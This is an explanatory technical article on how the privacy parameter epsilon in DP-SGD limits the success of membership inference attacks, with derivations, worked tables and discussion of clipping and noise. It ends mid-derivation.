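# How DP-SGD's epsilon limits membership inference, and what follows when an attack exceeds the limit

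## What are membership inference and differential privacy?

A membership inference attack uses a trained machine learning model, or its training updates, to decide whether a given record was in the training data. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one record from its data can change the probability of any output only by a limited amount. DP-SGD is the most common method for training neural networks with differential privacy. Each DP-SGD training run has a number, ε (epsilon), that limits how well any membership inference attack on that run can do.

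An attacker must already hold a record to test whether it was in the training data, but learning that it was often reveals something new about the person. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with a particular disease, perhaps to find the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data can conclude that the patient has the disease.

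*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) defined differential privacy for databases that answer statistical queries. The paper called it ε-indistinguishability, and Michael Schroeder suggested the present name (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017). *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added a second parameter, δ (delta). Ten years later, Shokri and colleagues ran the first membership inference attacks on machine learning models, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) turned earlier work on noisy training into DP-SGD, a practical method for deep networks. The way researchers score attacks today comes mostly from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which argued that the usual scores made it hard to see which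 attacks matter.

### How training leaves a trace

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the formula below writes together as θ. Training adjusts them with the help of a loss, a score for how badly the model does on one record. For a classifier the usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that record; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small random batch B of records, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction:

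θ ← θ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ, x), with the sum over the records x in B

Here ∇ℓ(θ, x) is the gradient of the loss on record x, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Training repeats this step many times and usually makes many passes through the whole dataset, often tens to hundreds. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversary Instantiation* that such networks also tend to have far more parameters than they need, so they have room to memorise details of individual records that don't improve accuracy.

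A record directly affects the model only through its own gradients, in the steps whose batch contains it. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. Ordinary SGD does neither, and it lowers the loss on the records it trains on, so a low loss suggests that a record was in the training data. The most basic membership inference attack computes the loss on a record and classifies it as a member if the loss is below a threshold.

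### The membership game

Researchers state the problem as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker.

1. The challenger takes a dataset and one further record, the target.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the target joins the dataset, and on tails it stays out.
3. The challenger trains a model on the resulting dataset and gives the attacker the target and some form of access to the model.
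4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member" and wins if the answer matches the coin.

In step 3, a black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its predictions, while stronger attackers see the parameters, or even every intermediate version of the model during training. Carlini and colleagues define the game slightly differently. Their challenger trains one model on a random sample of a population, and a coin flip determines whether the attacker receives a record from that sample or a fresh one. Their version measures an attack's average success over many records, while the version above fixes one target and compares two possible training runs, as differential privacy does.

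Two rates describe an attacker's performance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of games with the target in the data in which the attacker answers "member". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of games without the target in which the attacker wrongly gives the same answer. Most attacks compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so one attack can reach many pairs of rates. Suppose that an attacker plays 2,000 games, 1,000 with the target in the data and 1,000 without it, and tries two thresholds:

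| Threshold | "Member" answers, target in | "Member" answers, target out | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 10 | 6% | 1% | 52.5% |
| Lenient | 400 | 200 | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. An attacker who guesses at random has a curve on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

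In the table, the lenient threshold has the better accuracy, but its "member" answers are right less often. With the lenient threshold, 400 of 600 such answers are right, against 60 of 70 with the strict one. The gap matters more when members are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. The lenient threshold finds 40 of them but also flags 1,980 non-members, so about one in fifty of its "member" answers is right. An attack with a TPR of only 6% but an FPR of 0.01% finds six members and flags about one non-member, so about six in seven of its "member" answers are right.

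Early work relied on accuracy to measure attacks. Shokri and colleagues had the attacker train several "shadow models" on data similar to the target model's. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so it can use the shadow models' predictions to train a classifier that distinguishes a model's predictions on members from its predictions on non-members. Against models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% and 74%, respectively.

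Figures of this kind average over all users, so they can hide large differences between attacks. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. On 100,000 users, both have the same expected accuracy, with an average of 50,050 right answers. Attack B is useless in practice, but attack A completely exposes 100 people.

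The loss attack resembles attack B. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss attack had an accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack is most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. It could recognise non-members, as the 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all outside the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, together with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low end visible. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 0.1% as the usual focus of evaluation.

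Carlini and colleagues also built an attack for low FPRs, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). Models have a low loss on easy records whether or not they trained on them, so a single loss threshold for all records misclassifies some of them. LiRA instead calibrates for each record separately. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the target record and some without it, fits a bell curve to the losses of each group, and checks which curve makes the real model's loss on the target more likely. At low FPRs, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard it as the best black-box attack at extremely low FPRs.

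### Neighbouring datasets

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is private, because someone may later find a better one, as happened with LiRA. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it is a property of the training procedure itself. Its definition compares what the procedure does on two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one protected unit. The unit may be a single training record or all of one person's data, and the choice greatly affects how strong the guarantee is. For now, the unit is one record.

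The literature uses three definitions of what it means for two datasets to differ by one record. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. This matches the membership game, where a coin flip decides whether a record is included, and according to *Beyond Membership* (2025) it is the standard choice in deep learning and in most software libraries. Under zero-out, a blank record that contributes nothing replaces the real one. The two datasets then have the same size and training forms batches the same way for both, which *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives as a reason for using zero-out in model training. Under replace-one, any other record may replace the original.

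These choices affect what a given ε means. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding, removing or blanking one number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. At the same ε, a replace-one guarantee is therefore roughly twice as strong as either of the others, so a reader comparing the ε of two models has to check that both use the same kind of neighbour.

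### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, such as a training procedure with random batches and random noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability of any outcome on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability on the neighbouring dataset, plus δ. The inequality holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices, not from assumptions about the data. A deterministic algorithm cannot satisfy the definition unless it ignores its data.

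The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 2.7 for ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. Ponomareva and colleagues report that statisticians typically choose an ε below 1 for simple database queries, while deep learning practitioners usually accept values up to 10. At ε = 8, an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 without the record could have a probability of up to about 30% with it.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues use as an example, illustrates the formula. Each participant has a secret yes or no answer and reports it truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and falsely otherwise. With ε = 1.1, close to the logarithm of 3, the reported answer is true about three times in four. An observer who believes every "yes" correctly identifies 75% of the people whose true answer is yes and wrongly suspects 25% of the others, a ratio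 of 3, or e^ε. The researcher can still estimate the overall proportion of yeses because the rate of false answers is public.

The term δ allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit. DP-SGD needs it because the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise it adds cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) considers a procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full. Replacing one record changes the output only if that record is picked, which has probability 1/n, so the procedure satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Yet every run exposes somebody, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. With a million records, a δ of 10⁻⁵ would in the worst case let an attacker identify ten of them on average. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise does not fail this abruptly, because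 the same noise still gives a guarantee for any smaller δ above zero, with a larger ε.

### Which attackers the definition covers

The guarantee applies to any attacker, whatever they know. Any attack divides the possible outputs into those that lead to the answer "member" and those that lead to "non-member". The inequality holds for every set of outputs, so it holds for the "member" set of any attack, regardless of the computing power or outside information it uses. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues stress that this includes an adversary who knows D and D′ completely, and therefore knows every other record and the full content of the target, but is unsure which of the two datasets the algorithm received. Abadi and colleagues go further and let the adversary read the model's parameters and control some or even all of the other training data. Further computation on the output does not help the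 attacker either, as long as it does not use the data again.

Differential privacy still allows people to learn about a person from facts about the population. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a health insurer that learns from a clinical study how smoking relates to lung disease and raises its premiums for smokers. Alice smokes, so her premium goes up, but it would have gone up even if she had stayed out of the study. The guarantee concerns the difference between the world with Alice's record and the world without it, rather than the change in the insurer's beliefs after the study. No definition could keep every insurer's beliefs fixed and still let anyone learn from the study.

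Membership is a fact about Alice's record alone, so the guarantee applies to it in full. If S is the set of outputs for which an attacker answers "member", the two probabilities in the definition are the attacker's TPR and FPR, so ε and δ limit how far the TPR can exceed the FPR.

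## How does epsilon limit the ratio of true positives to false positives?

Differential privacy gives two inequalities that relate an attacker's TPR and FPR. One comes from the outputs for which the attacker answers "member", and the other from those for which it answers "non-member".

### Deriving the inequalities

Let D be a dataset that contains the target record and D′ the same dataset without it. The output of the training procedure M is everything the attacker gets to see, such as the final parameters or every intermediate version of the model. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "member". Then

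TPR = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and FPR = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Applying the definition to S gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This is the ratio limit. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) took it from earlier statistical work by Rob Hall, Alessandro Rinaldo and Larry Wasserman and applied it to membership inference in *That which we call private*. It also covers attackers who sometimes answer at random. If an attacker tosses coins in advance to choose S, the inequality holds for each set the coins can select, so it also holds for the average over the coins.

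The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped. An output outside S, for which the attacker answers "non-member", has probability 1 − FPR without the record and 1 − TPR with it. The second quantity is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of members that the attacker misses. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the resulting mirror limit:

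1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ

The ratio limit restricts how reliable a "member" answer can be, and the mirror limit does the same for a "non-member" answer. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, list two further inequalities. These limit how consistently wrong an attacker can be, because reversing the answers of a consistently wrong attack would make it a good one. They don't further restrict an attacker who does better than chance.

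### When δ matters

Dividing the ratio limit by the FPR gives

TPR/FPR ≤ e^ε + δ/FPR

The δ term, δ/FPR, is larger than e^ε only when the FPR is below δ · e^(−ε), which is about 1.4 in a million for ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same δ raises the largest possible ratio only from 7.39 to 7.40.

The ratio is undefined when the FPR is zero, but the original inequality still limits the TPR to δ. If δ is 10⁻⁵, an attacker with no false positives can identify the target in at most one in 100,000 of the training runs that include it. Evaluations usually report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 0.1%, where δ hardly affects the limit.

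### The largest possible true positive rate

An attacker has to satisfy both limits. Solving each for the TPR shows that it can be no larger than the smaller of these two numbers:

e^ε · FPR + δ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ)

The table ignores δ. Setting it to 10⁻⁵ would not change any entry at this precision.

| ε | e^ε | Largest TPR at FPR 1% | Largest TPR at FPR 0.1% | FPR above which the mirror limit is the tighter one |
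|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 12% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% | 5.46% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.034% |

At ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most about 7% of members. At ε = 8, that limit rises to nearly 100%.

At large ε, the limit has no effect unless the FPR is very low, because the TPR cannot exceed 100%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can be at most 1,000 times as large under any training procedure, so the ratio limit of 2,981 at ε = 8 excludes nothing. The ratio limit stops having any effect once ε reaches 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) at an FPR of 1%, or 6.9 at an FPR of 0.1%. The mirror limit still applies, but at ε = 8 it only requires the attacker to miss about one member in 3,000. At an FPR of one in 100,000, however, an ε of 8 limits the TPR to 3%.

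These figures are upper limits for every algorithm with the given ε, including one designed to expose a single person. Kifer and colleagues note that most private algorithms spread their ε over many queries, so the best attack on a particular algorithm may fall well short of the limit. They add that each (ε, δ) pair an algorithm satisfies gives its own limit and the lowest one applies, so reporting a single pair leaves out information.

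Their example comes from the 2020 US census, which used a relative of ε called ρ to describe its protection. With the ρ chosen for the redistricting data, the general ceiling on the TPR was 95% at an FPR of 5%. The best possible attack on the noise the Census Bureau actually added had a TPR of 74% at the same FPR. The noise in DP-SGD also has a lower curve of TPR against FPR than ε alone suggests, and the next section derives that curve.

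### Limits on the advantage

Many papers summarise an attack by its advantage, TPR − FPR, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. When half of the targets are members, the attack's accuracy is (1 + advantage)/2. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measure and the first limit on it in terms of ε. Two later papers tightened the limit, and all three versions follow from the inequalities above.

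Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1 when δ = 0. Subtracting the FPR from both sides of the ratio limit gives

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR

and the FPR is at most 1. The result is loose because an attacker with an FPR of 1 always answers "member" and has no advantage at all. Above ε = 0.69, the logarithm of 2, it exceeds 1 and excludes nothing.

Erlingsson and colleagues used the same inequality to replace the FPR instead. The FPR is at least e^(−ε) · (TPR − δ), so

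TPR − FPR ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · TPR + δ · e^(−ε) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) + δ · e^(−ε)

This limit never exceeds 1, but an attack could reach it only with a TPR of 100%, which the mirror limit rules out unless the FPR is also high.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, used both limits. Written with all the error rates on one side, they are

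FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε)(FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). The sum FPR + FNR equals 1 minus the advantage, so

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

No smaller limit holds for every (ε, δ)-private procedure, as randomised response will show below. With δ = 0, the three compare as follows:

| ε | Yeom and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues |
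|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.393 | 0.245 |
| 1 | above 1 | 0.632 | 0.462 |
| 2 | above 1 | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| 4 | above 1 | 0.982 | 0.964 |

These limits depend on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Yeom and colleagues use a membership game in which the attacker receives either a training record or a fresh one. Their proof makes a replace-one change, swapping a member for a fresh record, so an ε stated for add-or-remove neighbours may have to be doubled before the limits apply to that game. The add-or-remove ε can be used unchanged in the game with one fixed target, which is either present or absent.

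The advantage also doesn't show what happens at low FPRs. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang et al., 2020) derives a limit on the advantage for each FPR. At ε = 2, an attacker with an FPR of 1% can have an advantage of at most 0.064. The overall maximum of 0.762 requires an FPR of 12%.

With its strict threshold, the example attack in the previous section had a TPR of 6% and an FPR of 1%, a ratio of 6. If these were its exact rates and δ were negligible, the ratio limit would rule out any ε below 1.8. Its advantage of 0.05 would, on its own, rule out only ε below about 0.1. The lenient threshold, with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 20%, had four times the advantage, but its rates would rule out only ε below 0.7.

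### From ε to an attacker's belief

The ratio limit also restricts how much an attacker can learn from one trained model. Let the attacker's prior be the probability that the target is a member, as judged before seeing the model. The odds are this probability divided by its complement, so a prior of 50% means odds of 1 and a prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the probability of the observed output with the record, divided by its probability without the record. With δ = 0 that quotient is at most e^ε, so

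posterior odds ≤ e^ε · prior odds

| ε | Highest posterior from a prior of 50% | Highest posterior from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

The same ε can look strong or weak depending on the attacker's prior. At ε = 4, an attacker who already has a short list of likely members may become nearly certain, while one who picks names from a large population will still be wrong more often than right. In both cases, the logarithm of the odds rises by at most ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) finds the same additive structure in the best possible attack, which adds the logarithm of the prior odds to a score computed from the model's loss.

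Bernau, Eibl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit 𝜖 in differentially private deep learning*, propose using this relation in reverse to choose ε. A data holder first decides how confident an attacker with a 50% prior may become that a record is a member. A limit of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, so ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. This limit is easier to explain to a regulator than ε, but what a given ε guarantees depends on the prior. If only 1% of candidates are members, the same ε keeps the posterior below 9%.

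For δ > 0, Bernau and colleagues state that the limit on the posterior holds with probability 1 − δ. Kifer and colleagues warn that this common reading of δ is wrong. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the definition permits an output that has a probability of 9 in 100,000 with the record and 3 in 100,000 without it, because 9 is less than 2.72 × 3 + 1. This output triples the odds that the record was included, which exceeds the factor of e^ε ≈ 2.72, and it occurs with probability 9δ when the record is included. δ does limit the probability of an output that could never occur without the record. For an attacker whose "member" answers have a given FPR, the ratio limit gives the correct factor, e^ε + δ/FPR.

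Jayaraman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an attacker's precision, the share of "member" answers that are correct. Suppose that ε = 5 and there are 100 non-members for each member. At an FPR of 1%, the advantage can be as high as 0.98, but the precision is at most about 50%, because the attacker wrongly flags about one non-member for each member it finds. Lowering the FPR raises this limit only to about 60%, where it stays until the FPR is so small that δ matters.

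### The converse

The converse also holds. If TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ for every possible attack and every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions, then the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Take any set S of outputs and an attacker who answers "member" exactly when the output lies in S. This attacker's TPR and FPR are the two probabilities in the definition, so the limit for this attacker is the definition's inequality for S. Since S was arbitrary, the inequality holds for every set of outputs, as the definition requires.

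Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how well anyone can tell two neighbouring datasets apart. Their proof covers all ε and δ, extending an earlier result that covered one direction and δ = 0. An attack that truly exceeds the limit on even one pair therefore shows that the procedure does not have the claimed ε.

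For a single pair of datasets, the number of attacks to consider is smaller than it seems. The likelihood ratio test compares how probable the observed output is under each dataset and answers "member" when the ratio is high enough. As Kifer and colleagues recall, no other test has a higher TPR at the same FPR. Plotting the lowest FNR that any test can reach at each FPR gives the trade-off curve. For a procedure about which only ε and δ are known, Jayaraman and colleagues give the curve as

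lowest FNR = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · FPR, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)}

The second term comes from the ratio limit and the third from the mirror limit. On a graph, they are two straight lines that meet where the two error rates are equal. Each procedure has its own curve, which lies on or above both lines. The closer that curve is to the diagonal FNR = 1 − FPR, which describes random guessing, the better the privacy.

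### Randomised response reaches the limit

An attacker can reach every point on this curve if the procedure is randomised response, the survey technique from the previous section. Suppose that the secret is now whether the target record is in the dataset, and that the procedure publishes only the single word "in" or "out", which is true with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). An attacker who believes the published word has

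TPR = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and FPR = 1/(e^ε + 1)

The ratio of true positive rate (TPR) to false positive rate (FPR) is exactly e^ε at the corner of the curve, where the attack's advantage (TPR minus FPR) is the largest possible. At ε = 2, the corner has a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 12%, which gives an advantage of 0.762.

An attacker can lower the FPR by answering "member" to only some of the "in" reports, chosen at random. Answering "member" to 8.4% of them reduces the FPR from 11.9% to 1%. The TPR shrinks by the same factor, to 7.4%, which is the entry in the table above. An attacker who tolerates more false positives can answer "member" to every "in" report and to some of the "out" reports, which gives the points on the other straight line. All the ceilings in the table are therefore attainable.

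A small change makes the example work for δ > 0. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) includes a procedure that reveals the true answer beyond doubt with probability δ and uses randomised response otherwise. An attacker who always believes the answer has an FPR of (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) and a TPR of e^ε · FPR + δ, so the advantage exactly equals Humphries and colleagues' limit.

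Kairouz and colleagues have a stronger reason for using this kind of procedure as the worst case. David Blackwell's 1953 theorem shows that if one procedure's curve lies on or below another's for a given pair of datasets, anyone holding the first procedure's output can turn it into an output of the second by adding randomness, without looking at the data. Randomised response with a leak of δ has the lowest curve that ε and δ allow. An attacker can therefore learn from its output everything they could learn about that pair from any other procedure with the same ε and δ.

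The example shows that no smaller limit holds in general, but it does not show that any attack on a neural network comes close to the limit. A real training run produces millions of parameters, each affected by many records and by noise, rather than a noisy answer to whether Alice is present.

### Records that occur together

The proof compares two datasets that differ only in the target. Humphries and colleagues object that members of real training sets often resemble one another and differ from non-members. In their example, one of a city's several hospitals trains a model on its own patients, and the non-members are patients from the other hospitals. An attacker who doesn't know which hospital trained the model could only guess who the members are without access to the model. With access, the attacker may be able to infer which hospital trained it, which helps to identify the members.

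To see where the proof fails, let R be the other records in the dataset. The attacker usually doesn't know R, so the TPR and FPR are averages over the values that R may take:

TPR = Σ Pr(R | target in) · Pr[M(R with target) ∈ S]

FPR = Σ Pr(R | target out) · Pr[M(R without target) ∈ S]

For each value of R, the definition limits the ratio of the last factor in the first line to the last factor in the second. If the target's presence gives no information about the other records, the two weights Pr(R | …) are equal and the averages stay within the same limit. If the weights differ, the definition doesn't guarantee that limit for the averages. In an extreme case, all n records in a dataset are copies of one another, so changing the target changes all of them. Applying the definition n times then gives a limit of e^(nε). With ten copies and ε = 0.5, the limit on the ratio rises from 1.6 to 148.

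Humphries and colleagues then measured the effect on small neural networks, using standard attacks that were not designed to exploit the dependence. In one experiment they divided census records into two clusters of similar people, trained on 10,000 records from one cluster, and took 10,000 non-members from the other. The attacks' advantage was close to 1 at ε = 1 and above, although the limit for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46. The attacks were far weaker when the same records were split at random. In another experiment the non-members were half men and half women, while the share of men among the members varied. A network trained only on women's records at ε = 0.01 gave the attacker about the same advantage as a network trained without privacy on a balanced sample.

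More natural divisions had smaller but still visible effects. Training on hospital stays from a single health region of Texas made the attacks moderately stronger. On a dataset of only 920 heart patients, the advantage slightly exceeded the limit even after random shuffling. Humphries and colleagues attribute this to drawing members and non-members from one small pool without replacement, so a record in one group cannot be in the other.

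The objection has a good reply, and Humphries and colleagues themselves say that differential privacy is not at fault. If the hospital removed Alice's record and trained again, the new model would still reflect the hospital's patients, and an attack that recognises them would still answer "member" when it tested Alice. In the game with a fixed target this counts as a false positive, so the FPR is almost as high as the TPR and the attack has almost no advantage. The high advantage in the experiments comes from comparing Alice with patients of other hospitals, which is not part of the definition of differential privacy. Kifer and colleagues count an inference as a breach of privacy only if the use of the person's own record caused it. That is not the case here, nor was it for the smoker's insurance premium in the previous section.

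One of the experiments supports this reply. When at least three quarters of the members were men, the advantage could become negative, because women's incomes were easier for the networks to predict. The attacks took low loss as a sign of membership, so they flagged women among the non-members as members. Their results reflected a difference between the groups rather than a trace of any one record. Erlingsson and colleagues describe a cruder case, in which every training image begins with a 0 pixel and every test image with a 1 pixel. The attacker's advantage could then be large even against a model with very good privacy.

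Some dependence does come from the target's own record. Lassila and colleagues study graph neural networks, which make predictions about each person in a network partly from their contacts' data. Including Alice changes the model's loss on her contacts as well as on herself, and the best attack adds up all these changes. A guarantee for Alice has to cover all of them, because removing her would remove them.

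People whose records are in the data may care about more than what ε promises. If an attacker knows that Alice's hospital trains on the records of all its patients, learning that this hospital trained the model reveals that her record was used. An ε stated for one record does not limit this inference, because the attacker could identify the hospital just as easily without her record.

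## How do clipping and noise limit what one training step reveals?

DP-SGD gets its ε by changing how each SGD step combines the gradients in a batch. It limits how much any one sample (a training record) can add to the sum, then adds enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size.

Abadi and colleagues considered the simpler alternative of training normally and adding noise only to the finished parameters. But for a neural network, it is usually impossible to work out a useful limit on how much one record can change those parameters, and noise large enough to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Within a single step, a record affects the update only through its own gradient, which is easy to limit.

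### The DP-SGD step

Before training, the trainer chooses a sampling probability q, a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η and a divisor L close to the expected batch size. One step then works as follows:

1. Form a batch by including each record with probability q, independently of the others (Poisson subsampling).
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss separately for each sample in the batch.
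3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
6. Divide the noisy sum by L.
7. Multiply the result by η and subtract it from the parameters.

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C without changing its direction, and leaves other gradients unchanged. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a divisor computed from the actual dataset or batch can weaken the guarantee, so the divisor has to be a fixed number.

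Consider a model with two parameters, C = 1, and a batch of three samples, X, Y and Z, whose gradients have lengths 0.5, 2 and 10:

| Sample | Gradient | Clipped gradient | Clipped sum without this sample | Distance the sum moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | (1.4, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| Y | (1.2, −1.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | (1.1, 1.0) | 1 |
| Z | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, −0.4) | 1 |

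The full clipped sum is (1.7, 0.2), and removing any one sample moves it by at most 1. Without clipping, the sum would be (9.5, 4.8), and removing Z would move it by 10.

A quantity's sensitivity is the largest distance one sample can move it. The clipped sum has sensitivity C, whatever the batch size, the data or the number of parameters. Removing a sample takes away its clipped gradient and leaves the others unchanged, because every gradient in the step uses the same parameters θ. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, note that the sensitivity is C for add-or-remove and zero-out neighbours. Under replace-one it is 2C, because the new gradient may point opposite to the old one. The calculations below use add-or-remove neighbours.

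### Why the step needs both clipping and noise

With clipping but no noise, an attacker who knows θ, X and Y can compute the clipped gradients of X and Y and subtract them from the sum. The remainder is (0.8, 0.6) if Z was in the batch and zero if it was not, so the attacker never makes a mistake. Choosing the batch at random helps only a little, because whenever Z joins the batch, the sum takes a value that could not occur without Z, so δ would have to be at least q.

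Without clipping, the trainer does not know how much noise to add, because a neural network's gradients have no length limit known in advance. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides X fairly well, but removing Z moves the sum by ten standard deviations. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) points out that noise large enough to mask any possible record would make the computation useless.

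Ordinary training often includes clipping too, usually to keep the updates stable. Abadi and colleagues note that clipping the average gradient of the batch is usually enough for this purpose. This limits a single sample's influence much less than clipping each gradient does. In the example, the average of the three raw gradients has length 3.5, and clipping shortens it to (0.89, 0.45). Without Z, the average is (0.75, −0.60), which is already shorter than 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Removing Z therefore moves the clipped average by 1.06. If the trainer instead clips each gradient and divides the sum by 3, removing a sample moves the result by at most 0.33.

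The difference between clipping the average and clipping each gradient grows with the batch size L. If only the average is clipped, one very long gradient can determine its direction, so removing that gradient can move the clipped average by up to 2C, whatever the batch size. Clipping each gradient reduces this limit to C/L. For L = 1,000, clipping only the average would therefore require 2,000 times as much noise for the same protection. *DataGuard* (2026), a paper on private training in accelerator chips, reports that models can reach similar accuracy with either kind of clipping, and that clipping each sample's gradient is what hides whether a particular record was present. As the case without noise shows, clipping does this only in combination with noise.

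### Reducing the attack to one number

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows all the other records. Here the attacker also sees the parameters before and after the step and knows C, σ, L, η and which other samples are in the batch. Suppose the target, if it is in the dataset, is always in this batch. In real training, a record in the dataset joins each batch only with probability q, which protects it further.

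Ertan and van Dijk show how this attacker can reduce the whole update to one number. The attacker reverses the last two operations of the step to get the noisy sum, then subtracts the other samples' clipped gradients. The remainder is noise alone if the target is absent, and noise plus the target's clipped gradient v if it is present. The number is how far the remainder extends in the direction of v.

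Suppose the target is Z, σ = 1 and the noise drawn is (0.5, −1.0). With Z in the batch, the remainder is (1.3, −0.4), and its component in the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 1.3 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.8. Without Z, the remainder is (0.5, −1.0), and the component is −0.2. The two components differ by 1, the length of the clipped gradient.

This number contains all the information the attacker can use. The Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction and independent between perpendicular directions, so the rest of the remainder has the same distribution whether or not the target is present. A larger model therefore gives no extra protection against this attacker. With a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise is about 1,000 times as long as a clipped gradient, but the attacker ignores all of it except the part along v.

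In the worst case v has the full length C. Write N(m, s²) for a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The number then comes from N(0, σ²C²) without the target and from N(C, σ²C²) with it. Dividing by C leaves a choice between

N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²)

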